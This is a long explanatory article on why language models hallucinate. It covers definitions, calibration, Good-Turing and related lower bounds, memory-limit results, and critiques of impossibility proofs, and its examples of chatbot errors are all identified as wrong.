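# Hallucination in language models: whether it can be reduced to acceptable rates, and what it means for high-stakes use

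## What is a hallucination in a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text, like those behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. A hallucination is a plausible statement that the model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the document it should be based on. The word came into use in machine translation, where it described output unrelated to the source sentence. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how its meaning then widened to cover unsupported summaries and, later, false claims about the world.

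### How a model produces text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, take the opening "So long and thanks for" and pretend that the vocabulary has only four words. "All" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Generating an answer of several paragraphs takes hundreds of these steps.

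A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable token. The software turns a score u into a probability by computing e^(u/τ), where τ is the temperature, and dividing by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. The figures above are for τ = 1. The probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and to 0.95 at τ = 0.1. When τ is near zero, the same prompt yields the same text every time, but the most probable continuation can still be false.

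A language model answers a question by predicting what text comes next. After the question "Who wrote the book *The Origin of Species*?", a well-trained model gives a high probability to "Charles" and, once "Charles" has been added to the text, a high probability to "Darwin". The model doesn't look up the author in a separate step unless the developer has connected it to a search engine or a database.

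The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the model receives enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web, and predicts each token from the ones before it. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty. The penalty therefore depends on what people wrote, not directly on whether it was true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that statements in the training text aren't labeled true or false.

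Post-training then changes the probabilities that the pretrained model assigns to next tokens, though the model still works by predicting them. Developers train it on sample instructions with good responses, and on people's choices between pairs of responses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a further method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for tasks such as mathematics and code, where correctness matters and developers can check it. Post-training therefore does reward correct answers to some extent, mainly where they are easy to check.

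*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers three chatbots gave in November 2025 when asked "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude named a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which it said traded on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. PGGB stands for PanGenome Graph Builder, a genetics tool for representing the variation among many genomes, which its developers describe in *Building pangenome graphs* (2024).

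Web text contains countless sentences that give an acronym with its expansion, so a model can easily predict that the answer should be a few capitalised words, usually with the right initials. Claude's fund is an exception, since its name does not fit the letters. The content is harder to predict because few texts mention this particular acronym. The sampling step still has to produce a token, and once it has produced "Polynomial", "Gaussian" becomes likely to follow, much as "Darwin" did after "Charles". The same process produces the false answer and the true one, and a reader cannot tell them apart by how fluent the text is.

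### Factual errors, faithfulness errors and fabrications

*HAD* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations, defines them as output that appears credible but is factually incorrect or unfaithful to the context provided. A factual error contradicts real-world facts. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model says Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. A faithfulness error contradicts or adds to a document the model was given. In another of their examples, a news article reports that a company had revenue of $2.1 billion, missing analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion. The model's summary gives the correct revenue but says the company exceeded expectations.

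The same sentence can be an error of one kind but not the other. Suppose a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where Holmes lives, answers that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summarisation would mark this as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who tests general knowledge would mark it correct. Liu and colleagues propose that anyone who measures hallucination should state what counts as the truth, how much of it is available to the model, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Under their formal definition, an output counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false on those terms. The definition also allows a claim to be "unknown", unlike an older convention in summarisation research, which counts any detail missing from the source as a hallucination even if it is true.

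A fabrication is a hallucination that invents a specific thing, such as a court case, a quotation or a test result. Claude's investment fund is a fabrication, but the Murakami error is not, because he and the prize both exist and only the pairing is wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports more fabrications, from three chatbots that were asked what Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, had titled his doctoral thesis. They gave three different titles, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007. One placed the thesis at Harvard and another at MIT. The real thesis has a different title and dates from 2001. Models that handle other media also fabricate. Image-describing models report objects that are not in the picture, and speech recognisers transcribe words that nobody spoke.

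### What hallucination is not

To lie, a speaker must believe a statement is false and want someone else to believe it. The PGGB answers show no sign of either. As far as anyone can tell from the outside, training had left no usable link between the four letters and the name of the genetics tool, so the models were not withholding it.

A model can hallucinate without bad training data. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that pretraining creates pressure towards false statements even when every sentence in the training text is true. The web also contains many mistakes and half-truths, and a model that repeats a popular misconception is reproducing its training text accurately. Some researchers exclude these copied errors by reserving "hallucination" for output with no basis in the training data or the prompt. Most tests count both kinds of error, because a grader who sees only a wrong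 answer can't tell them apart. Better source text would fix the copied errors but wouldn't remove the pressure from pretraining.

Outdated knowledge is also different from hallucination. A model may keep naming an office-holder who left after its pretraining cut-off date. That answer was once true, unlike "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Developers address the problem by further training and by connecting models to databases of recent facts, which, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, keeps a model current without repeating pretraining. The two problems overlap when someone asks about an event after the cut-off date and the model, having no information about it, makes up the details.

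### Calibration and abstention

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often things turn out to be true. If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred different days and it rains on about seventy of them, the forecaster is calibrated at that level of confidence. A calibrated forecaster can still have little skill. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help people decide which days to take an umbrella.

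A language model has two sets of probabilities to check: those it assigns to tokens, which pretraining tends to calibrate, and any confidence expressed in its text, as in "I am 90% sure". Readers usually see neither. Asked for an obscure person's birthday, a model may spread its probability thinly over the whole calendar, but it outputs a single date, stated as flatly as it would state Einstein's. Kalai and colleagues asked an open model for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, requesting an answer only if the model knew it. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

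A model can abstain instead of guessing by saying "I don't know", declining to answer, or asking for more information, such as the field in which the user came across PGGB. An abstention is also a string of tokens, so the model produces it only if training has made it more probable than a guess.

A well-calibrated model can still hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues note that a model could answer every question wrongly, give each answer a confidence of 0%, and be perfectly calibrated. Whether such answers do harm depends on whether the user sees and heeds the confidence rating.

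### The dispute over the word

"Hallucination" comes from the Latin *hallucinari*, to wander in the mind. According to the survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), psychiatrists such as Jean-Étienne Esquirol narrowed it to false perceptions without any external stimulus. One objection to using the word for language models is that a chatbot inventing a thesis title is not perceiving anything. Another survey, *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), uses the term but first distinguishes its technical sense from the medical one.

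One proposed replacement is "confabulation", the clinical word for the false accounts that some patients with brain damage produce to fill gaps in memory, with no intent to deceive. It fits the PGGB case well, because the model filled a gap fluently and without deceit, but it fits other cases less well. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, found that models often answer correctly when a question they got wrong is reworded, so they already had the information. The paper calls these errors "semantic illusions" and keeps "confabulation" for errors that no rewording repairs. The meaning of "confabulation" is already about as unsettled as that of "hallucination", since Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, use it for answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the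 next. If a model gives the right date on Monday and a wrong one on Tuesday, the error would seem to be confabulation by Li and Du's definition but not by Kim and colleagues'.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, prefer the term "bullshit" to "hallucination". They take it from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom a liar misrepresents the facts, or his beliefs about them, while a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to. They argue that chatbots cannot be concerned with truth and exist to produce text that appears concerned with it, so neither "lying" nor "hallucinating" describes what they do. They also think the choice of term matters because metaphors shape what the public and policymakers expect of a technology.

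*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a reply, objects that calling a model's output bullshit "misapplies Frankfurt's concept to a non-agentive system". The objection has some force. In the passage of Frankfurt quoted in the Language Log post *ChatGPT is bullshit*, the bullshitter necessarily tries "to deceive us" about his enterprise, and it is doubtful that a model tries to do this. The weaker charge of indifference to truth still describes pretraining rather well, though it fits less well with post-training that rewards verified answers. Bullshit in Frankfurt's sense also need not be false, so the label applies to "Charles Darwin" as much as to "Perfect Guard Group Buy". It describes the process behind both answers but is useless for counting errors, whereas "hallucination", the term that has stuck, at least refers to something countable.

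### Why definitions change the measured rates

Researchers do not all define hallucination the same way. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, and four reported making that distinction in their own work.

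The choice changes the figures considerably. Kim and colleagues took questions that two small open models had answered wrongly and asked them again in about ten different wordings. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 98% of the errors counted as hallucinations. Adding an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" lowered the figure to 68%. Part of that drop comes from the labelling rule, which labels a question "uncertainty" if the model never gets it right and expresses doubt in at least one of the tested conditions, even though it may still give the same false answer to the original wording without expressing doubt.

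Even with an agreed definition of hallucination, calculating a rate requires choosing a denominator. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the remaining 63.2%. The older o4-mini abstained on only 2.6%. Dividing their counts gives the last two rows below.

| Measure | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
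|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: correct answers as a share of all questions | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Overall error share: wrong answers as a share of all questions | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Hallucination rate: wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 24.8% | 96.7% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions attempted | 56.5% | 78.9% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. Its error rate is 3.7 times as high across all questions, but only 1.4 times as high across the questions each model attempted. The hallucination rate measures how often a model guesses instead of abstaining when it lacks the right answer. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer they already have needs the error rate on attempted questions (the last row), where even the more cautious model was wrong more often than right.

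## Why does training on true text still produce false statements?

A language model trained only on true sentences can still produce false ones, because to predict new text well it has to give some probability to sentences it has never seen. A model that copied out a random training document would never state a falsehood, and neither would one that answered everything with "I don't know". Pretraining produces neither, because both are bad at predicting new text. The copying model, for example, gives zero probability to any sentence missing from its training data, so its penalty of −log p is infinite when such a sentence appears. How often a model hallucinates depends on how much of the probability it gives to unseen text falls on false statements.

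### Estimating what the training data left out

The share of sentences in a training set that appear only once is a good estimate of the total probability of the true sentences the set left out. Alan Turing devised this method and I. J. Good published it in 1953, so statisticians call it the Good-Turing estimate. Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 1,000 birds, and 80 of them are the only one of their species in the log. The estimated chance that the next bird belongs to a species not in the log is 80 in 1,000, or 8%.

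The reason is that any bird in the log was equally likely to come last. If the birdwatcher logs one more bird, for a total of 1,001, that bird belongs to a new species exactly when its species appears once in the whole log. The chance of this therefore equals the expected share of birds in the log whose species appears once. One bird hardly changes that share, so the first 1,000 are enough to estimate it. The birdwatcher doesn't need to know how many species exist or how common each one is. Under a guarantee quoted in the 2025 preprint from OpenAI, an estimate from a million independent observations has a 99% chance of being within 0.6 percentage points of the true value.

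For training data, the corresponding count is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Suppose 20% of the examples that give someone's birthday are the only mention of that birthday in the data. Then about 20% of future birthday statements from the same sources will be about people whose birthdays are not in the data.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this estimate into a lower bound on hallucination. One of their examples is a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, but if a model generates whole sentences of this type, almost all of them will be false, because it can describe far more lunches than people actually ate. Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary, meaning that no rule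 lets anyone work out a missing one from the rest. An inequality such as 572 < 120,523 is systematic, because a model that has learned how numbers work can judge it without having seen it before.

Their bound applies to models that are calibrated, in a sense adapted to text generation. A model is calibrated if, for every probability it uses, the statements to which it gives that probability have the same probability, on average, in real text. The definition applies to whole statements, not tokens. Old models that predicted each word from the previous two were calibrated at the level of words, but they rarely hallucinated because they mostly produced gibberish.

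A model that gave unseen statements no probability at all would be miscalibrated by at least the missing share that Good-Turing estimates. A calibrated model therefore has to produce unseen statements. If the facts are arbitrary, it cannot tell the unseen truths from the far more numerous unseen falsehoods, so it gives them similar probabilities and nearly all of what it produces from this group is false. With n training documents, the result is that, with at least 99% probability,

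hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here the hallucination rate is the share of the model's output that is false. The last two terms are small when plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts and the training set is large. If half of the posts about people's lunches appear only once in it, a calibrated model should hallucinate about half of the lunches it describes.

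More data does not necessarily help. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many collections whose item frequencies follow a power law, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once, no matter how large the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicates from training data, which turns some repeated facts into facts that appear only once.

### Generating text is harder than judging it

The lunch model has no prompts and no way to abstain. Kalai and colleagues later added both and derived the bound from a more general result that covers all kinds of errors. That result compares producing a valid response with answering the question "Is this response valid?"

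Every plausible response belongs to either a set V of valid responses or a set E of errors, and |V| and |E| are the number of responses in each. Consider a test in which each item must be labeled as valid or as an error. Half of the items are valid responses, sampled in proportion to how often they occur in the training text, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random.

Any language model can serve as the classifier, because it assigns a probability to every response. The rule is to label a response valid if the model's probability for it is above 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. Each error has a probability of 1/|E| of being the one picked for the error half. If the model's probabilities are right, a response above the threshold is therefore more likely to have come from the valid half. Theorem 1 relates the mistakes on this test to the mistakes in the text the model generates:

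error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of all outputs that are errors, so abstentions count as valid. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of real text that lie above the threshold.

The proof deals separately with the two ways to misclassify an item. Each error above the threshold makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. These errors therefore add at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.

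Valid responses below the threshold are harder to handle because generating one isn't an error. Suppose that 30% of real text lies below the threshold. Real text is half of the test, so the classifier gets 15% of the test wrong here, and the proof must show that errors make up about 30% of the model's output. If the model is calibrated, about 30% of its output also lies below the threshold. Very little of this can be valid, because each of the |V| valid responses there has a probability of at most 1/|E|, for a total of at most |V|/|E|. The rest must be errors. If the model's share below the threshold differs from 30%, the difference is δ. The two subtracted terms therefore account for the valid responses that the model produces with low probability and the mismatch between its output and real text.

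For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, |V|/|E| is small, since each person has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. The training objective gives a reason to expect δ to be small too. Suppose 30% of real text but only 20% of the model's output lay below the threshold. Raising all the probabilities below it by a constant factor, and lowering the others to compensate, would reduce the average penalty. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the penalty under such a rescaling has magnitude δ. As long as δ is not zero, this simple adjustment would still reduce the penalty, so training a network flexible enough to make it should lead to a small δ. A small δ is a weak requirement, since even a model that gives every response the same probability meets it.

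The comparison with classification helps predict which errors a pretrained model will make. Correct spelling follows patterns that a classifier can learn, so pretrained models rarely misspell. A classifier does badly if there is no pattern to learn, as with birthdays, or if the model cannot represent the pattern. For example, a model that sees only the previous two words must give "her mind" the same probability after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of", and likewise for "his mind". If the two prompts are equally common, the model is wrong at least half of the time.

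Counting letters is a more recent example of a poor fit between model and task. According to OpenAI's preprint, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. Better models can remove errors like this, but not errors about facts missing from the training data, such as a person's birthday.

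### Birthdays and capital cities

Theorem 3 applies the result to arbitrary facts. Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of possible answers and independent of the answers to all other questions. The training data contains N examples, all of them true, and some may be abstentions. The singleton rate counts questions that the data answers exactly once, as a share of all N examples. With at least 99% probability, any training algorithm produces a model for which

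error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The 2 in the second term is there because each question has two valid responses, the correct answer and "I don't know".

Suppose a model is trained on 100 million examples about birthdays, with a singleton rate of 20%. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.0055. The natural logarithm of 100 million is about 18.4, which makes the third term (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or about 0.0146. The floor is therefore 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − δ, or about 18% minus δ. Kalai and colleagues also give a rounder version, in which a singleton rate of 20% means the model hallucinates on at least 20% of birthday facts. The two versions differ more for small datasets. With one million examples, the third term grows to about 0.118 and the floor falls below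 8%. With 10,000 examples, the formula gives no floor.

The proof relies on the fact that training cannot depend on answers missing from the data, so the missing birthdays can be treated as if they were drawn after training. Suppose the classifier accepts 10% of the possible dates for a person whose birthday it never saw. It then has a 90% chance of rejecting the true date and a 10% chance of accepting a random wrong one. These two error rates average 50%, whatever share of dates the classifier accepts. Doubling this misclassification rate gives the full missing share, which the singleton rate estimates.

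A calibrated model can also get close to this floor. OpenAI's preprint describes a simple algorithm that memorises every answer in the training data. For the remaining questions, it abstains as often as people do in real text and otherwise picks an answer at random. It is perfectly calibrated, and in the birthday example its error rate is at most about 20.1%. Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem, because a calibrated model abstains on a question as often as people do, and people who write about someone's birthday usually know it.

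Nearly every capital city appears in the training data many times, so the singleton rate for capitals is close to zero and the right-hand side of the inequality is negative. Since an error rate can't be negative, the bound gives no information here. In practice, models rarely get capitals wrong. The bound also depends on which questions people ask, because the theorem assumes that users ask the same mix of questions as in training. A model whose users ask mostly about obscure people could be wrong much more than 18% of the time.

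The theorem does not explain invented references to books and articles, which were among the most notorious early hallucinations. People publish work to publicise it, and a title usually appears on personal web pages, in CVs and in several indexes, so the singleton rate should be low. The theorem gives only a minimum rate of hallucination, so these errors do not contradict it. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause. Even a network with far more parameters than there are articles has to use those parameters for many other things.

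### Tests of the singleton relation

Testing the relation directly requires knowing every fact in the training data and how often it appears. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, therefore built small datasets from facts in the film database IMDb. Each fact included an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied how often facts were repeated and trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 sampled statements. Each model then generated 10,000 statements.

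As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. A slope of one half is compatible with the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns tried to fit exact coefficients, but these varied with the type of model and the data. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the relation but does not provide a formula for predicting hallucination rates in other models.

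In the same study, researchers trained four older language models, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on invented biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower singleton rates again went with fewer hallucinations. In a second experiment, they kept the singleton rate at about 28% and changed miscalibration by repeating 5% of the biographies ten times in the last third of training. For the smallest T5 model, miscalibration rose and the hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%, as the theory predicts.

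This reduction is less useful than it may seem. Hallucination here means false statements in biographies that the model generates freely, and repetition makes the model more likely to generate biographies it has learned well. When the researchers asked the model for a particular person's details, accuracy stayed about the same with repetition but kept improving slowly under ordinary training. The timing that helped T5 made GPT-2 worse, and GPT-2's design is closer to that of current chatbots. Repeating examples early in training helped GPT-2, but only by 8–10%. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for *PNAS*, which published it, so a test by researchers with more distance from the theory would be useful.

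### Hallucination from limited memory

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, studied whether a model could avoid hallucinating on an easier task, where it only has to recognise what it was taught. In their setting, a model learns a finite list of random facts and may treat everything else as false. It doesn't need to guess at unseen truths, so the argument from missing birthdays no longer applies. The only constraint is the memory available for the list.

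Limited memory still leads to errors, for much the same reason as in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that software uses to check whether an item belongs to a list. A program could store a ten-bit fingerprint of each fact instead of the fact itself, and check a claim by comparing its fingerprint with the stored one. Every true claim would pass, but a false claim would also have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching, and nothing in memory would then distinguish it from a true one.

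Guo and Li prove that when facts are rare among plausible claims and the penalty is the logarithmic one used in training, the best possible strategy is to give every fact the same high confidence. Under this strategy, the model gives most non-facts a confidence of zero but gives a fraction q of them the same confidence as the facts. This requires log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact, so each extra bit per fact halves q.

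Even a small q can mean many false claims. One of the paper's experiments uses 10,000 random 13-digit identification numbers. There are 10 trillion such numbers, so a model with ten bits of memory per fact would accept almost 10 billion false ones, about a million for each true one. Recognizing this list perfectly is possible in principle and takes about 31 bits per number. The memory needed to reject every false claim grows without limit as the number of plausible claims grows.

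This result is relevant to the invented references that the singleton rate does not explain. Under this penalty, a model with limited memory does best by recalling all the facts and accepting some falsehoods along with them, rather than by forgetting some of the facts. A confidence threshold does not help a model that has reached this optimum, because any threshold low enough to let the facts through also lets the hallucinations through.

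A system that is allowed to reject some facts can wrongly accept fewer non-facts. Under the paper's formula for yes-or-no decisions, a system with ten bits of memory per fact that accepts all the facts also accepts about one non-fact in a thousand. If it may reject half of the facts, the best achievable rate is about one in four million. The gain comes from using its memory for fewer facts during training, not from applying a stricter cut-off afterwards.

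In the experiments, small networks trained from scratch on 15,145 random strings of letters behaved roughly as predicted. They gave some non-facts the same high confidence as facts, and used about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for their level of error. Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with two billion parameters, came within 14–22% of the minimum when the researchers fine-tuned it on random numbers and on real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The networks hallucinated more when training put more weight on recognising facts, so Guo and Li advise putting more weight on rejecting non-facts.

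All of these experiments deliberately limited memory. The fine-tuning, for instance, changed only a small set of added parameters. Nobody has measured how much memory a leading model devotes to article titles, so the theory can't yet predict how many references such a model will invent. Another limitation is that the theory describes how a model judges a claim it is given, which is not quite the same as what it writes when asked for a reference.

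### New statements and false ones

Kalai and Vempala's bound leaves open whether a model could avoid hallucinating by being badly calibrated. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that bad calibration is not enough in the same mathematical setting. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements that are not in its training data. Since the training data is all true, a model that hallucinates must innovate. They prove that a model that innovates also almost always hallucinates.

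Suppose there are at most K true statements, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true given the training data. The chance that any unseen statement is true is then at most K divided by the number of unseen statements. If that ratio is one in a million, there is at least a 99% chance that at least 99.99% of the model's new output is false, whether or not the model is calibrated.

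Das and Srivastava also prove a weaker bound that holds with even higher probability. The proof considers how a model might distribute its probability over new statements. If the model spreads the probability widely, most of it falls on false statements, because so few of the possible statements are true. If it concentrates the probability on one statement, that statement is almost certainly false, because the model has no basis for choosing a true one. Neither of these bounds weakens as the training set grows. Under the same assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound does weaken, and it becomes vacuous for a large enough training set. Their version with a fixed error term needs an additional assumption about how probability is spread over unseen statements.

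The theorem depends almost entirely on the assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for facts such as what a stranger ate for lunch, but wrong for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can produce a correct sum that appears nowhere in its training data. The theorem also treats a statement as true only if it appears in the source that the training data came from. If that source is Wikipedia, a true statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination. The theorem therefore does not show that a model must choose between saying something new and being right. It applies where there is no pattern to learn and no feedback, and Das and Srivastava note that checking outputs and retraining on the results may reduce hallucination while the model continues to produce new statements.

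Their main experiment is only weak evidence about factual errors. They trained simple word-prediction models on 2,350 customer reviews, then had people and four language models judge whether each generated text was a review. The share judged not to be reviews closely tracked the innovation rate. But a text can be a review even if the meal it describes never happened, so the judges were mostly detecting incoherence.

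### How a model can escape the bounds

Despite the title of their paper, Kalai and Vempala write that their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable. Their bound and Theorem 1 both subtract miscalibration, so the lower bound falls as a model departs from the statistics of real text. A model can therefore avoid hallucinating under these bounds if it stops imitating the training text when it lacks the answer. Proofs based on computability theory and on generating languages from examples make other assumptions and need a separate answer.

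The figures below apply Theorem 1 to three possible models, assuming that a person's birthday is absent from the training data and that real text about the person always gives the true date.

| Model's response | δ | Floor on the error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 365 dates, with equal probability | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The same wrong date every time | 1 | None | 100% |
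| "I don't know" every time | 1 | None | 0% |

The model that spreads its probability evenly is calibrated and nearly always wrong, and its error rate is almost exactly the lower bound. The other two models are both as miscalibrated as possible, but one is always wrong and the other is never wrong. Giving up calibration removes the lower bound, but whether errors fall depends on what the model does instead.

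Post-training can teach a model to abstain. OpenAI's preprint reproduces a comparison in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala consider this consistent with their theory, since post-training had also reduced hallucination. The comparison is suggestive at best, because neither bound uses calibration over four answer options.

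A model must give up calibration only in the sense of matching the frequencies of real text, and its stated confidence can still be accurate. For example, a model could abstain on every birthday it had not learned, say "I am 95% sure" about the rest, and be right about 95% of those. Its confidence would be perfectly calibrated in the sense forecasters use, even though the model would be miscalibrated by the standard of Theorem 1. Whether developers train models to behave this way depends largely on how they score them.

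OpenAI's preprint describes a trivial system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else, so it avoids errors by answering almost nothing. A model with broader coverage must, for example, distinguish the birthdays it has learned from those it hasn't. Guo and Li analyse this recognition problem. If the model's memory is too small for the facts it was trained on, it will either accept some false dates or abstain on some birthdays that were in its training data. Retrieval eases this constraint because facts in an external database don't have to fit inside the network.

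## Do the impossibility proofs show that hallucination can never be eliminated?

The impossibility proofs show that no model can answer every conceivable question correctly. They do not show that models must keep getting ordinary facts wrong, though people often cite them for that stronger claim. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), for example, concludes that "hallucination-free LLMs are mathematically impossible". The proofs also define hallucination in different ways, and some of the definitions count an honest "I don't know" as a failure.

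### The diagonal argument

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a computable function, meaning a program that accepts any text and always finishes with an output. It treats the truth as another function, which gives exactly one correct output for every input. Under the paper's definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from the correct one on at least one input.

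The proof uses Georg Cantor's method for showing that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a numbered list of models, in which each stage of a model's training is a separate entry. Every question is a finite string, so the questions can be numbered too. The table shows how four imaginary models answer questions about numbers.

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
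|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| Model 3 | 8 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Constructed truth | 8 | 5 | 10 | 7 |

The proof builds the bottom row from the rows above it. The correct answer to question 0 can be anything except model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 can be anything that neither model 0 nor model 1 gave, and so on. In this example, the correct answer is always one more than the largest of the excluded answers. Model 3 gets the first three questions right, but it is wrong on question 3 and every later question. Every other model is also wrong on the question with its own number and every later one, so each model is wrong on infinitely many questions. More training doesn't help, because the list already includes the versions of the model that more training would produce.

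The list can include every program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. According to Xu and colleagues, this covers all current language models. The list cannot include every computable function that always finishes, because the bottom row would then be computable, so it would have to be on the list and differ from itself. For computable models in general, the paper therefore proves only the weaker result that each model gets some truth function wrong, possibly a different one for each model.

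The argument is weak because Xu and colleagues choose the truth after the models have answered, in order to contradict them. An examiner who could decide the right answers after reading a student's paper could fail any student, whatever the student knew. They extend the result to real systems by arguing that their formal world is part of the real world. This does not follow, because nobody chose people's birthdays or the names of capital cities to contradict a model. The truth constructed for a list of models is also computable, so some program not on the list answers every question correctly.

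The argument has more force for questions that need more computation than a model can perform. One of the paper's examples is listing every string of length n from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 40, the list has about 1.1 trillion entries, so no current model could write it out. But a model that replied "That list is too long for me to write" would not be saying anything false. The reply counts as a hallucination only because the definition treats any output except the list as one.

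### Undecidability and Gödel's theorem

Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024), in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, appeal to two classic results. Alan Turing proved that the halting problem is undecidable, which means that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that if a set of axioms is consistent, can be listed by a program, and is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, then there are arithmetical statements it can neither prove nor disprove.

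According to Karpowicz's *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), Banerjee and colleagues argue from incompleteness that a model cannot verify its responses, because its training data is incomplete, and they reduce the detection of hallucinations to the halting problem. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that every stage of a model's operation has a non-zero probability of producing hallucinations, and that better architectures, data or fact-checking cannot eliminate them.

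The existence of undecidable problems does not imply that models must make everyday false statements. An undecidable problem is an infinite family of questions that no single program answers correctly in every case. Any finite set of questions is decidable, because a program can store the answers. Banerjee and colleagues describe a model dating Neil Armstrong's moon walk to 1959 instead of 1969, but finding that date is not an undecidable problem. Similarly, a training set that lacks someone's birthday is incomplete in the everyday sense, not in the sense of Gödel's theorem, which is about what follows from axioms.

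Even the halting problem doesn't force a program to give false answers. A checker could run any program it is asked about for a million steps, answer "It stops" if the program has stopped by then, and otherwise answer "I don't know". It would never be wrong. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor disprove. A model asked whether the hypothesis is true can correctly reply that those axioms don't settle the question.

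The claim that hallucination always has a non-zero probability is true of ordinary sampling. The formula that turns scores into probabilities gives every token some chance, so a model could in principle produce any sentence. But the claim is weak, because it holds whether the probability is one in ten or one in a trillion.

### Infinitely many errors with negligible probability

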